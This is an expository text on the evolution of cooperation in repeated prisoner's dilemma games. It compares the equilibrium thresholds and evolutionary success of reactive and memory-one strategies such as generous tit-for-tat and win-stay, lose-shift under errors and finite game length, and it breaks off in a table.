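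When two TFT players are alternating between cooperation and defection, the player due to retaliate can cooperate instead. This lowers that player's payoff by c in the current round. If there is a next round, which happens with probability δ, the partner cooperates instead of retaliating, which raises the forgiving player's payoff by b. The forgiving player cooperates in that round either way. If the alternation continued, the same choice would come up again two rounds later with the same loss and gain, so forgiving gives the player a higher expected payoff if δb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, this requires an expected length of more than 1.5 rounds, but with b = 1.5 it requires more than three.

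## When cooperation holds against defectors

Forgiveness repairs cooperation between two GTFT players, but a defector also benefits from it. For cooperation to last in a population, switching to defection must not raise a player's payoff. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no other strategy earns more against it than it earns against itself, so when everyone uses it, nobody gains by being the only one to switch. ALLD is always a Nash equilibrium, but cooperative strategies are equilibria only under certain conditions.

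The definition covers every alternative, including strategies that remember hundreds of rounds, but it is enough to compare the prescribed move with the opposite one after each possible outcome of the last round, assuming that the player returns to the strategy in the next round. If no single deviation of this kind raises the payoff, no plan with many deviations does either. Removing the last deviation from a plan never lowers the payoff, so removing them all, from last to first, doesn't lower it. The result also holds for plans that never end if δ is below 1, because rounds in the far future then have almost no effect on the payoff. The infinite game is the limit as δ approaches 1.

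When players make errors, every outcome occurs sooner or later, so in equilibrium neither player can gain by deviating after any of the four. Without errors, two cooperative players see only CC, so their responses to the other outcomes matter only as threats.

### The threshold for reactive strategies

Suppose the partner uses a reactive strategy (p, q). A player who cooperates instead of defecting loses c at once. In the next round the partner intends to cooperate with probability p instead of q, and errors shrink the difference to (1 − 2ε)(p − q). That round takes place with probability δ, so the expected return is δ(1 − 2ε)(p − q)b. There are no later effects, because the partner's move in the round after that depends only on what the player does next. Cooperating therefore pays if

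δ(1 − 2ε)(p − q)b > c.

This condition is the same in every round, whatever happened before. If it holds, the best reply is to always cooperate. If the return is below c, the best reply is to always defect, and if it equals c, every strategy earns the same.

Now let the partner be a copy of the player. A strategy that responds to the partner (p > q) differs from both ALLC and ALLD, so when players make errors it can be a best reply to itself only in the case of equality:

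p − q = c / (δ(1 − 2ε)b).

Since p − q cannot exceed 1, a cooperative reactive equilibrium exists only if

b/c ≥ 1 / (δ(1 − 2ε)).

The most cooperative of these equilibria has p = 1, so it is GTFT with g = 1 − c/(δ(1 − 2ε)b). With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, g is about 0.59, compared with two thirds in the infinite game without errors. Raising ε to 0.2 lowers g to 0.38. Errors and short games both weaken the partner's response to a defection, so the strategy must be less forgiving to compensate. At the threshold, g is 0 and the strategy is TFT.

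*Reactive Strategies* (Baklanov, 2021) analyzes an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma whose benefit is twice the cost. Any two reactive strategies with p − q = 1/2 form an equilibrium, and each fixes the other player's payoff. For example, two players who both use (5/6, 1/3) cooperate two thirds of the time. The most cooperative symmetric equilibrium is GTFT with g = 1/2. Baklanov's equilibria use only probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because otherwise the opening moves could affect the long-run payoffs. Errors meet this requirement by keeping every actual probability between ε and 1 − ε. The two actual probabilities then differ by at most 1 − 2ε, so Baklanov's condition becomes the threshold above at δ = 1.

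Without errors the requirement is looser. Two GTFT players then never defect against each other, so q only has to be low enough to deter defection. In the donation game, Hilbe and colleagues' conditions for partner strategies reduce to opening with cooperation, p = 1 and q < 1 − c/(δb). For TFT this means b/c > 1/δ, the same threshold as above with ε = 0. Errors shrink this range of q to a single value. However, *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* shows that when errors are vanishingly rare, almost all partner strategies remain approximate equilibria, meaning that any gain from deviating is arbitrarily small.

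### The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift

Suppose both players use WSLS. If their last moves matched, both intend to cooperate, and each earns (1 − ε)(b − c) on average in the next round. If their last moves differed, both intend to defect, and each earns ε(b − c). A match is therefore worth (1 − 2ε)(b − c) more than a mismatch. The advantage lasts only one round, because the players' next moves are equally likely to match in both cases.

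After a match, a player who cooperates instead of defecting loses c. The partner cooperates with probability 1 − ε, so cooperating produces another match with probability 1 − ε and defecting produces one with probability ε. Cooperating thus raises the chance of a match by 1 − 2ε. The match pays off only if another round follows, so cooperating is worthwhile if δ(1 − 2ε)²(b − c) ≥ c, or

b/c ≥ 1 + 1 / (δ(1 − 2ε)²).

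After a mismatch, WSLS prescribes defection, and the partner will probably defect too. Cooperating would lower the player's payoff by c and make a match less likely, so it is never better than defecting, and the inequality above is the only condition.

ALLD is the deviation that breaks WSLS. In the infinite game without errors, a WSLS player facing ALLD cooperates every other round, because it returns to cooperation after each mutual defection. The defector averages b/2 per round and two WSLS players get b − c each, so WSLS holds if b is at least 2c, which matches the formula. For finite games without errors, the partner condition of Hilbe and colleagues becomes b/c > 1 + 1/δ, which also matches the formula. Their general condition also covers Axelrod's payoffs, for which TFT is a partner if δ exceeds 2/3. WSLS would need a δ above 1, so it is never a partner under those payoffs.

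### How errors and short games move the thresholds

The table gives the lowest b/c at which each kind of strategy can be a cooperative equilibrium. The last column shows the generosity of the reactive equilibrium when b = 3c.

| Error rate | Continuation probability | Reactive | WSLS | g of GTFT at b = 3c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | δ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| ε = 0.05 | δ = 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.59 |
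| ε = 0.2 | δ = 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| ε = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 0.17 |

WSLS has the higher threshold in every row, and errors raise it faster. Part of the gap comes from the size of the reward. A player who cooperates with a reactive partner gains a chance of receiving b in the next round, whatever that player then does. WSLS players must themselves cooperate in the round that rewards them, so they gain only b − c. Errors can also disrupt WSLS at two points, by preventing the match that cooperation was meant to produce and by spoiling the joint cooperation that should follow. With a reactive partner, the reward depends only on the partner's next move.

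When b = 3c, WSLS is an equilibrium of the infinite game only if the error rate is at most about 15%, while reactive equilibria exist up to 33%. Without errors, WSLS is an equilibrium only if games last at least two rounds on average, compared with one and a half for reactive strategies.

GTFT, the reactive equilibrium, is also more cooperative than WSLS. At its equilibrium generosity, GTFT cooperates with itself at a rate of 1 − εb/(b − c), whatever the length of the game. WSLS cooperates with itself at a rate of 1 − ε(1 + δs + δs²), where s = 1 − 2ε. At or above the WSLS threshold, b/(b − c) is at most 1 + δs², so errors always reduce cooperation less under GTFT. With b = 3c, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, the rates are 0.925 for GTFT and 0.873 for WSLS.

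### Why the reactive equilibrium is only a tie

The weakness of the reactive equilibrium is that players have no incentive to stay with it. Against GTFT, the return on cooperating exactly equals the cost, so ALLC, ALLD and every other strategy earn the same as GTFT earns against itself.

This reflects a more general result. In *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) prove that in additive games without discounting, some unconditional strategy is always a best reply to a reactive strategy. A game is additive if each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own move and another that depends on the other player's, as in the donation game. Suppose a player facing a reactive partner, however long that player's memory, is replaced by one who cooperates at random at the same overall rate. The partner cooperates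 as often as before, so neither payoff changes. The random player's payoff is a weighted average of what ALLC and ALLD would earn, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. In the donation game, the condition derived above for reactive partners leads to the same conclusion when players make errors and the game may end.

*Can I afford to remember less than you?*, the 2025 paper by the same three researchers that led to this result, covers longer memories. Against a partner who reacts to the player's last n moves, the player needs to remember only n − 1 of their own. The result requires an additive game, and Axelrod's payoffs are not additive. With those payoffs, ALLC and ALLD both average 3 per round against the reactive strategy (1, 0.5), but a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting averages 3.25. That player gets 5 when defecting, because the partner is responding to a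 cooperation, and 1.5 on average when cooperating, because the partner is responding to a defection.

The next table shows what a single player would earn per round in four populations, with b = 3, c = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.9.

| Everyone else uses | The player uses the same strategy | The player uses ALLC | The player uses ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1.47 | 1.78 | 0.49 |
| GTFT, g = 0.59 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
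| WSLS | 1.75 | 1.05 | 1.53 |
| Grim | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.39 |

TFT resists ALLD easily but is not an equilibrium when moves can fail. Selection then favors ALLC in a TFT population, because ALLC players defect only by mistake, provoke less retaliation, and so earn more than TFT players. In a GTFT population with the equilibrium generosity, ALLC earns the same as GTFT and can spread by chance (neutral drift).

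Any amount of drift toward ALLC makes defection profitable. Suppose a share f of a large GTFT population switches to ALLC. ALLC players do not respond to their partner's moves, so the average return on cooperating falls from c to (1 − f)c. The cost is still c, so each cooperative move loses fc on average. Since all players meet the same mix of partners, those who cooperate less earn more, and ALLD earns the most. If TFT players drift in instead, cooperating returns more than it costs, and ALLC players earn the most. As ALLC then spreads, the average return falls again.

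In games without errors, drift toward ALLC opens a TFT population to ALLD in the same way. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, and it also works in the opposite direction. In an ALLD population, a version of TFT that opens with defection plays exactly like ALLD and can drift in. Once it is common, a player who cooperates twice at the start and then copies the partner can invade and bring cooperation back. García and van Veelen had earlier proved, in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), that when δ is large enough, every equilibrium has some neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage.

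Lesigang and colleagues also tested how easily mutants can invade different kinds of reactive equilibrium. They used a donation game without errors and with a third move, a partial form of cooperation in which a player gives up less and helps less. They generated 100 random equilibria of each kind and exposed each one to 100,000 random reactive mutants. Mutants invaded equalizers, the strategies that give every co-player the same payoff, more often than any other kind. The equilibrium version of GTFT is an equalizer. Equilibria in which everyone always makes the same move were harder to invade. With errors, reactive strategies in the donation game cannot form a cooperative equilibrium of that kind, because some defections always occur.

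### What WSLS gets for its higher threshold

Above its threshold, WSLS is strictly better than any alternative in a population of WSLS players. Defecting after a match or cooperating after a mismatch loses payoff, and errors make every history possible, so a mutant that differs from WSLS after even one history earns less. In the table, ALLD earns 1.53 per round in the WSLS population, while the WSLS players earn 1.75. ALLC earns only 1.05 because WSLS players exploit it after a mistake, so it cannot drift in and make it easier for ALLD to invade.

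Errors therefore raise the benefit WSLS needs but remove the neutral mutants that could undermine it. In a game without errors, WSLS and ALLC players always cooperate with each other, so ALLC can drift into a WSLS population just as it drifts into a TFT population. Hilbe and colleagues note that stepping-stone invasions are always possible unless players sometimes make mistakes. The proofs that no strategy is safe from indirect invasion concern error-free games, so they do not apply to WSLS when players make errors and the benefit is above its threshold.

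WSLS is a strict equilibrium only above the threshold. If b falls from 3 to 2 in the example, WSLS players earn 0.87 from each other, but a single ALLD player among them earns 1.00. GTFT is still an equilibrium if its generosity is adjusted to 0.38. Its players then earn 0.90 from each other, and any other strategy also earns 0.90 against them.

### Punishing for longer

Some memory-one strategies of the form (1, 0, 0, x) resist defectors at a lower b/c than WSLS does. Here x is the probability of cooperating after mutual defection, so x = 0 gives Grim and x = 1 gives WSLS. In the infinite game without errors, an ALLD player gets b when such a partner cooperates, then nothing for an average of 1/x rounds until the partner cooperates again. The defector's average payoff is therefore bx/(1 + x), which is at most b − c if b/c ≥ 1 + x. The conditions of Hilbe and colleagues extend this to finite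 games and require b/c > x + 1/δ. With b = 1.5c in the infinite game, WSLS fails but any x below 0.5 deters ALLD.

A low x slows recovery from mistakes. Errors also sometimes lead to mutual defection, after which randomizing is a best reply only if cooperating and defecting are equally good. When errors are very rare and the game is infinite, cooperating at that point rather than defecting changes the player's total payoff by (b − c)/x − c. This is zero only at x = b/c − 1, the value at which ALLD breaks even. With a smaller x, the player would do better by always cooperating after mutual defection. The gain is small when errors are rare, since mutual defection then seldom occurs, so these strategies are approximate equilibria.

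Grim does not randomize and so avoids this problem. For Grim players, mutual cooperation is worth more than a WSLS match, because it tends to last. Having just cooperated together, rather than not, is worth (1 − 2ε)(b − c)/(1 − δ(1 − 2ε)) in total. The one-step check then gives

b/c ≥ 1 + (1 − δ(1 − 2ε)) / (δ(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)).

For the four combinations of ε and δ in the table of thresholds, the minimum b/c for Grim is 1, 1.2, 2.1 and 2.7, only slightly above the reactive thresholds. There is also an upper limit on b/c, which is about 5.7 at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.9. Above that limit, a Grim player would rather cooperate after a failure, in the hope that the partner cooperates by mistake.

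Between these limits, Grim is strict in the same way as WSLS, and both ALLC and ALLD earn less in a Grim population than Grim players do. But at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, Grim players cooperate with each other in only 53% of moves. With b = 2 and c = 1, where WSLS fails, they each earn 0.53 per round, while GTFT players, whose equilibrium is only a tie, earn 0.90.

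## Which strategies evolve when errors are rare and games are long

When errors are rare and games are long, a cooperative reactive equilibrium exists at almost any benefit above the cost, while WSLS needs a benefit of about twice the cost. Yet when Baek and colleagues compared the two kinds of strategy in the same evolving population, WSLS sustained cooperation over the wider range of costs. The thresholds don't determine what evolves because they apply to a population that already uses the strategy. A strategy's long-run share also depends on how often mutation produces it and on which mutants can replace it.

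### One mutant at a time

The population has 100 members, and each plays the infinite donation game against all the others with an error rate of 0.01. The population evolves by a Moran process, a standard model for populations of fixed size. At each step, one individual dies at random, and another's offspring takes its place and inherits the parent's strategy. An individual's chance of being the parent is proportional to its fitness, 1 + wF, where F is its average payoff and w is the selection strength. Baek and colleagues set b = 1 and add c to every payoff so that none is negative. With c = 0.2, members of a population of full cooperators have a fitness of 1.10 at w = 0.1 and 11 at w = 10, compared with 1.02 and 3 in a population of full defectors.

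A single mutant in a population of N can die out or spread until everyone uses its strategy. The probability that it takes over is the fixation probability,

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_j Π_i (g_i/f_i)),

where the sum runs over j from 1 to N − 1 and the product over i from 1 to j. Here f_i and g_i are the fitness of a mutant and of a resident when there are i mutants. If the two are always equal, every term of the sum is 1 and ρ = 1/N, or 0.01 in a population of 100. Chance plays a large part. A mutant that is always 10% fitter than the residents takes over in only about one case in eleven. One that is always 10% less fit takes over about three times in a million.

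Baek and colleagues assume that mutations are so rare that each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arises. The population therefore almost always uses a single strategy and occasionally jumps to another. With n strategies, each of the n − 1 others is equally likely to be the next mutant, so the probability of a jump to any one of them is its fixation probability divided by n − 1. These jumps form a Markov chain. Its stationary distribution, which does not depend on the mutation rate, gives the share of time that the population spends with each strategy. The cooperation rate of the whole strategy set is the average of the self-cooperation rates, weighted by these shares. The assumption of rare mutation affects the result, since Nowak found much more cooperation in large populations with frequent mutation.

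This calculation is exact for the deterministic sets, which contain 4 reactive and 16 memory-one strategies. The stochastic sets are infinite, so Baek and colleagues approximated them by restricting the probabilities to a grid, with steps of 0.02 for reactive strategies and 0.2 for memory-one strategies. They also simulated Imhof and Nowak's process, in which each mutant draws its probabilities at random and its fixation probability is the chance that it replaces the resident strategy. The two methods gave similar results.

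### The cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC

Evolution among the four deterministic reactive strategies mostly follows a cycle because of their payoffs against each other. The table shows the row player's payoff per round for b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.96 |
| TFT | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| ALLC | −0.96 | 1.95 | 1.98 |

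A lone TFT player among defectors earns slightly less than they do. But two TFT players earn 1.00 from each other, so TFT has the advantage once a few are present. In a TFT population, ALLC players have a large advantage. ALLD then easily invades the ALLC population, and the cycle starts again. Sometimes anti-tit-for-tat replaces ALLC and is then replaced by ALLD, but removing anti-tit-for-tat from the set of strategies changes little.

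ALLD lasts longest because it is the hardest strategy to replace. For these payoffs and w = 0.1, the fixation probability is about 0.015 for a TFT mutant among defectors, 0.023 for an ALLC mutant in a TFT population, and 0.032 for an ALLD mutant in an ALLC population. In the case that Baek and colleagues illustrate, a TFT mutant among defectors has a fixation probability of 0.013, and the population spends 61.9% of the time at ALLD. ALLD was the most common strategy at both selection strengths and every cost they examined.

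They confirmed this for the limit of weak selection, in which w approaches zero. Every strategy then has a share close to 1/n, and those with a positive coefficient L have slightly more. To calculate L for a strategy, add what it earns against itself and against another strategy, subtract what the other earns against itself and against the first, and average the result over all n strategies. Among the four reactive strategies, L is c(1 − 2ε) for ALLD, zero for TFT and anti-tit-for-tat, and −c(1 − 2ε) for ALLC. The benefit b cancels out, so TFT does not get ahead even when b is much larger than c.

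Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, had already found the same cycle in a finite population with only ALLD, ALLC and TFT, but with more cooperation on average. The population could spend almost all of its time with TFT, even though ALLD was the only strict equilibrium. In their model, ALLC replaces TFT because the model lowers TFT players' payoff for the complexity of their strategy, as García and Traulsen (2025) note in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*. In the infinite game of Baek and colleagues, ALLC replaces TFT because errors halve cooperation among TFT players.

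The results also depend on which strategies are included. García and Traulsen argue that the set of ALLD, ALLC and TFT is biased because two of its three strategies cooperate. They compared it with larger sets in an error-free game with b = 3c and a population of 20, and found that the small set overestimates cooperation by a modest but noticeable amount. They recommend including every strategy that uses the same information. Baek and colleagues do this, except that they ignore the opening move, which has no effect in an infinite game with errors.

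### Win-stay, lose-shift among sixteen strategies

With the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, the result depends on the cost of cooperation. In one of two cases that Baek and colleagues illustrate at w = 0.1, the cost is low and WSLS has the largest share, 26.0%, compared with 10.9% for ALLD. Each strategy would have 6.25% under an equal division. They call WSLS evolutionarily robust because no mutant has a fixation probability above 1/N in a WSLS population. ALLD is not robust, because TFT, WSLS and the strategy (0, 0, 1, 0) can all invade it.

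When the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b is high, ALLD has a 26.6% share and WSLS 7.8%, and ALLD, Grim and (0, 0, 0, 1) can invade WSLS. The shift from WSLS to ALLD comes near c/b = 1/2, where WSLS also stops being an equilibrium. In the limit of weak selection with rare errors and b = 1, L is (151 − 89c)/240 for WSLS and c for ALLD, so WSLS has the higher L when c is below 151/329, or about 0.46.

WSLS resists every mutant, but its share is only 26% because selection is moderate. At c/b = 0.2 and selection strength w = 0.1, an ALLD mutant takes over a WSLS population with a probability of about 0.005, half that of a neutral mutant. At w = 10, the probability is below one in ten million. WSLS is therefore almost the only strategy in the long run when selection is strong and c/b is low.

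Remembering one's own move therefore makes a large difference among deterministic strategies. WSLS is both hard to exploit and safe from ALLC when the cost of cooperation is low, but none of the four deterministic reactive strategies is both.

### Randomness helps reactive players

Among stochastic reactive strategies, which can both retaliate and forgive, Baek and colleagues found two clusters of common strategies at c/b = 0.2 and w = 10. One was close to ALLD, and the other consisted of generous strategies that nearly always return cooperation and sometimes forgive defection. The generous cluster raised cooperation well above the level that deterministic reactive strategies reached. At c/b = 0.6, the population seldom adopted generous strategies, and defectors predominated.

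They also calculated which strategy has the highest L in the limit of weak selection. That strategy is generous only if c/b is below about 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.4, it never cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it cooperates with a low probability after a defection. Above 0.4, it is ALLD.

These limits are far below c/b = 0.98, the cost at which GTFT stops being an equilibrium in an infinite game with ε = 0.01. In *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, LaPorte and Nowak (2023) explain much of the gap with a simpler model that they solved analytically. In their model, a random reactive mutant replaces the resident strategy whenever it earns more against the resident than the resident earns against itself. With a small probability μ, the mutant takes over regardless of payoff.

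Which mutants succeed depends on the resident strategy's p − q, which is how much more likely its players are to cooperate after a co-player cooperates than after one defects. If p − q is greater than c/b, mutants gain by cooperating with the residents, and any mutant with a higher self-cooperation rate takes over. If p − q is smaller, any mutant with a lower rate takes over. Reciprocators can thus be replaced by a mutant that cooperates more than they do but retaliates too little to keep p − q above c/b, and the next successful mutants will be less cooperative.

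Suppose that mutants always have p > q. Among such strategies with a given self-cooperation rate, one drawn at random has p − q > c/b with probability (1 − c/b)². This probability is the same for every rate, so it is also the probability that each new resident retaliates this strongly, whatever strategy the population used before. At b = 3c it is only 44%. LaPorte and Nowak prove that the average cooperation rate exceeds one half when this probability does, which requires c/b below 0.293, or a benefit more than about 3.4 times the cost. The result does not depend on μ.

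The conditions are stricter if mutants can also have p < q, meaning that they cooperate more often after the opponent defects than after it cooperates. With μ = 0.0001, cooperation then exceeds one half only when c/b is below 0.225, and GTFT is the most common strategy only when c/b is below 0.224. LaPorte and Nowak point out that this is close to Baek and colleagues' limit of 0.25. Even the smallest payoff advantage is decisive in LaPorte and Nowak's model, whereas the 0.25 is for weak selection, so the agreement suggests that the low limit depends more on the supply of mutants than on the strength of selection.

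At high costs, randomness does a little harm. Generous strategies then take longer to appear, and overly generous ones replace them more easily. When the population consists of defectors, one in three mutants in the deterministic set is TFT, so reciprocators return sooner.

### Randomness can hurt memory-one players

At c/b = 0.2, the stochastic memory-one strategies that evolved resembled WSLS. Players almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation, usually cooperated after mutual defection, and tended to defect when the last moves had differed. At c/b = 0.6, most players kept defecting after mutual defection. In the limit of weak selection, a variant of WSLS has the highest L up to c/b of about 0.45. This fully cooperative variant leads over a much wider range of costs than the generous reactive strategy, which leads only up to 0.25.

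| Strategy set | Leading cooperative strategy | Leads up to c/b of about |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic reactive | none | – |
| Deterministic memory-one | WSLS | 0.46 |
| Stochastic reactive | a variant of GTFT | 0.25 |
| Stochastic memory-one | a variant of WSLS | 0.45 |

The limits in the table are for weak selection. Baek and colleagues also compared the cooperation rates of the four sets at w = 10, and the memory-one sets generally had higher rates there too. But when the cost of cooperation was low, the deterministic memory-one set had a higher rate than the stochastic one.

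They give two reasons. First, a deterministic mutant gives the opposite response to WSLS after at least one outcome of the last round, so strong selection removes it, but a stochastic mutant can differ from WSLS so little that selection hardly opposes it, and ALLD may invade that mutant more easily. Second, the population often settles on imperfect versions of WSLS, (1, 0, 0, x) with x below 1, which recover slowly from errors.

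Allowing intermediate probabilities hardly extends the range of costs in which a WSLS-like strategy leads. Imperfect versions of WSLS with a low enough x deter ALLD even when c/b is above one half, where WSLS itself fails, but they don't last when errors occur. Mutants with a somewhat higher x recover from mistakes faster, earn more and replace them, until x is high enough for defectors to invade.

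### The strategy that cooperates only when exploited

For costs between those that favor WSLS and those that favor ALLD, the memory-one strategy with the highest L is (0, 1, 0, 0). Its players cooperate only if they cooperated in the last round and their partner defected.

Two such players normally defect. If one cooperates by mistake, that player keeps cooperating and the other keeps defecting until the next mistake. When errors are rare, the pair spends half its time in mutual defection and half with exactly one player cooperating, so each earns (b − c)/4 on average. An ALLD mutant would earn more, b/3, because it exploits its partner a third of the time and is almost never exploited, since it goes back to defecting right after a mistake.

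The strategy does well because a random stochastic mutant is almost never exactly ALLD. Most mutants have some chance of cooperating after each outcome. If a mutant cooperates while exploiting a resident, the result is mutual cooperation, after which the resident goes back to defecting. The residents therefore treat the mutant almost as ALLD players would, and it earns exactly its payoff against ALLD, −c·pDD/(1 − pCD + pDD), which is less than (b − c)/4. Baek and colleagues compare this to a rudimentary form of kin recognition, since the residents sometimes cooperate with each other but defect against nearly everyone else.

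They conclude that one must ask how likely a mutant is to arise, as well as whether it could do better than the residents. A test against ALLD would rule out (0, 1, 0, 0) at once, but ALLD almost never arises in a population whose mutants draw all four probabilities at random.

### Rarer errors and more extreme mutants

Uniform random draws also rarely produce strategies such as WSLS, because all four probabilities have to be close to 0 or 1. Baek and colleagues therefore repeated the memory-one comparison with mutants drawn from a U-shaped distribution, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.1. About 64% of its values are within 0.01 of 0 or 1, compared with 2% for uniform draws. As a result, roughly one mutant in six has all four probabilities in that range, instead of one in six million.

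With ε still at 0.01, this raised cooperation only marginally for most costs. When ε was also reduced to 0.0001, cooperation among stochastic players rose much more, especially at intermediate costs. The successful residents were close to Grim. They nearly always cooperated after mutual cooperation and rarely after any other outcome, but they cooperated after mutual defection often enough to restore mutual cooperation.

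The strategy (1, 0, 0, 0.1) shows why both changes were needed. An ALLD player earns only about b/11 per round against it, which is less than mutual cooperation yields unless the cost of cooperating is very high. But after mutual defection, two players using this strategy need 118 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation. At ε = 0.01, a mistake interrupts cooperation after about 50 rounds, so they spend most of their time defecting. At ε = 0.0001, cooperation lasts about 5,000 rounds between interruptions, and they cooperate nearly 98% of the time. Like other imperfect versions of WSLS, such strategies are not stable. But when mistakes are this rare, mutants that recover faster gain very little, so one can take a long time to take over.

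García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, dropped the assumption that every strategy is equally likely to mutate into every other. The alternatives they considered reasonable led to less cooperation than uniform mutation, both in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game with costly punishment. The benefit of U-shaped mutation therefore does not extend to all non-uniform mutation.

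The advantage of memory-one strategies in this study was also found under a narrow range of conditions. Baek and colleagues kept δ at 1 and used only two error rates, both small. They reported the lower one only for memory-one strategies, so they compared memory-one and reactive strategies only at ε = 0.01. At that rate, WSLS is an equilibrium of the infinite game up to c/b = 0.49. The limit falls to 0.26 in the infinite game at ε = 0.2, and to 0.32 at ε = 0.01 in a game of two expected rounds, so frequent errors or short games would remove much of the range in which WSLS did so well.

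## Which kind of strategy favours cooperation at each error rate and game length

Frequent errors and short games narrow the range in which WSLS is stable, but they also weaken tit-for-tat and its generous variants. Sun and colleagues therefore varied the error rate and game length together for both reactive and memory-one strategies, and summarized each strategy set in a single number, the cooperation indicator 𝓛. They found that memory-one strategies help cooperation more when errors are rare and games are long, and that reactive strategies help more otherwise.

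### Players on a network

In the model, players occupy the nodes of a network and play the repeated donation game with their neighbours. Players occasionally imitate a neighbour and are slightly more likely to copy one with a higher payoff. Very rarely, a player tries a new strategy from the set. Because exploration is rare, the population nearly always uses a single strategy, and because selection is weak, it uses each strategy for almost the same share of the time.

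If payoffs had no influence, the shares would be equal and the average cooperation rate would be one half. Selection favors cooperation if it raises the rate above one half. Sun and colleagues calculated how large b/c must be for selection to do this.

In a one-shot game, the critical ratio, which Sun and colleagues call τ, depends only on the network. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) derives it for any network under weak selection. Imitation spreads strategies locally, so cooperators tend to have cooperating neighbours, but they also compete with other players nearby. Cooperation spreads only if a cooperator earns more than a random player two steps away. In simulations, the formula remained accurate when cooperating reduced a player's fitness by up to 2.5%.

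When each of N players has k neighbors, τ follows from expressions in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022):

τ = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2).

With 50 players and four neighbors each, τ is about 4.6, so a cooperative act must produce about 4.6 times the payoff the cooperator gives up. With 25 neighbors each, τ is infinite, so no benefit is large enough. In a well-mixed population, where all players are neighbors, τ = −(N − 1) for N players, or −49 for 50. A negative τ also rules out cooperation. Allen and colleagues note that selection can then favor spite, in which a player lowers its own payoff to harm someone else.

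### How repetition changes the threshold

In the repeated game, Sun and colleagues found that selection favors cooperation if b/c exceeds

(𝓛τ + 1) / (τ + 𝓛),

where 𝓛 depends on the strategy set, the error rate and the continuation probability, but not on the network. In the infinite game without errors, 𝓛 is 5 for the deterministic reactive strategies and 529/239, or about 2.2, for the deterministic memory-one strategies. With τ = −49, the required ratios are

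- reactive: (5 × (−49) + 1) / (−49 + 5) = 244/44, or about 5.5;
- memory-one: (2.213 × (−49) + 1) / (−49 + 2.213), or about 2.3.

On the network with four neighbors, the repeated-game thresholds are about 2.5 and 1.6, compared with 4.6 in the one-shot game. Repetition thus makes cooperation possible in the well-mixed population and lowers the threshold for it on the sparse network.

The roles of 𝓛 and τ in the formula are symmetrical, and they are easier to compare as reciprocals:

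c/b < (1/τ + 1/𝓛) / (1 + 1/(τ𝓛)).

The network contributes 1/τ and repetition contributes 1/𝓛, and the two add up when both are small. In a very large well-mixed population, 1/τ is close to zero, so 1/𝓛 is the highest cost-to-benefit ratio at which selection favors cooperation. If 1/𝓛 is zero (𝓛 is infinite), repetition adds nothing to the one-shot game, and if it is negative, repetition harms cooperation. Higher values of 1/𝓛 are always better, whereas 𝓛 itself jumps from plus to minus infinity as a set of strategies goes from slightly useful to slightly harmful.

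In a well-mixed population, 1/𝓛 has to exceed 1/(N − 1) before any benefit is large enough. For 50 players that is about 0.02.

### Where the number 5 comes from

The threshold follows from the pairwise payoff comparison that Baek and colleagues averaged to get their coefficient L. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, review this comparison for large well-mixed populations. Let s be a strategy's cooperation rate against itself, and let x_ij be the rate at which i cooperates with j. In the donation game, the advantage of strategy i over strategy j is

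(b − c)(s_i − s_j) − (b + c)(x_ij − x_ji).

The first term is the gain from cooperating more with one's own kind. The second is the loss from being exploited by the other strategy. To find the effect on cooperation in the population, multiply the advantage by s_i − s_j and average over all pairs. Let G be the average of (s_i − s_j)², and H the average of (s_i − s_j)(x_ij − x_ji). Selection then favors cooperation if (b − c)G > (b + c)H. When G is larger than H, this means that b/c must exceed

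𝓛 = (G + H) / (G − H).

In a one-shot game the only deterministic strategies are cooperating and defecting. Cooperators gain as much from each other, relative to defectors, as they lose to defectors, so G = H and 𝓛 is infinite.

In the repeated game, the deterministic reactive set has eight members, because each of the four rules can open with either move. Without errors, three of them always cooperate with themselves in the long run (both versions of ALLC, and TFT opening with cooperation), three never do, and the two versions of anti-tit-for-tat do so half the time. This gives G = 3/8. The exploitation that matters for H is by ALLD against ALLC and anti-tit-for-tat, and by anti-tit-for-tat against ALLC. No strategy exploits TFT in the long run. This gives H = 1/4, and 𝓛 is (5/8)/(1/8) = 5.

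In the infinite game with errors, both versions of TFT cooperate with themselves half the time, whatever their opening move. TFT then no longer adds to the gain from cooperation. G and H both become (1 − 2ε)²/4, and 𝓛 is infinite for every error rate above zero, which is another instance of the order-of-limits problem. This agrees with Baek and colleagues' result that weak selection favors ALLD, whatever the cost of cooperation, when players choose among the four deterministic reactive rules.

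### Reactive strategies need games of medium length

For games of finite expected length, the same sum over the eight strategies gives a short formula. Let d = 1 − δ and u = δ(1 − 2ε), and suppose that errors begin in the second round, as Sun and colleagues assume. Then

1/𝓛 = d²u² / [(d² + u²)(1 − u²)² + d²].

| 1/𝓛, deterministic reactive set | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | Infinite game |
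|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 0.118 | 0.205 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| ε = 0.01 | 0.113 | 0.159 | 0.028 | 0 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0 |

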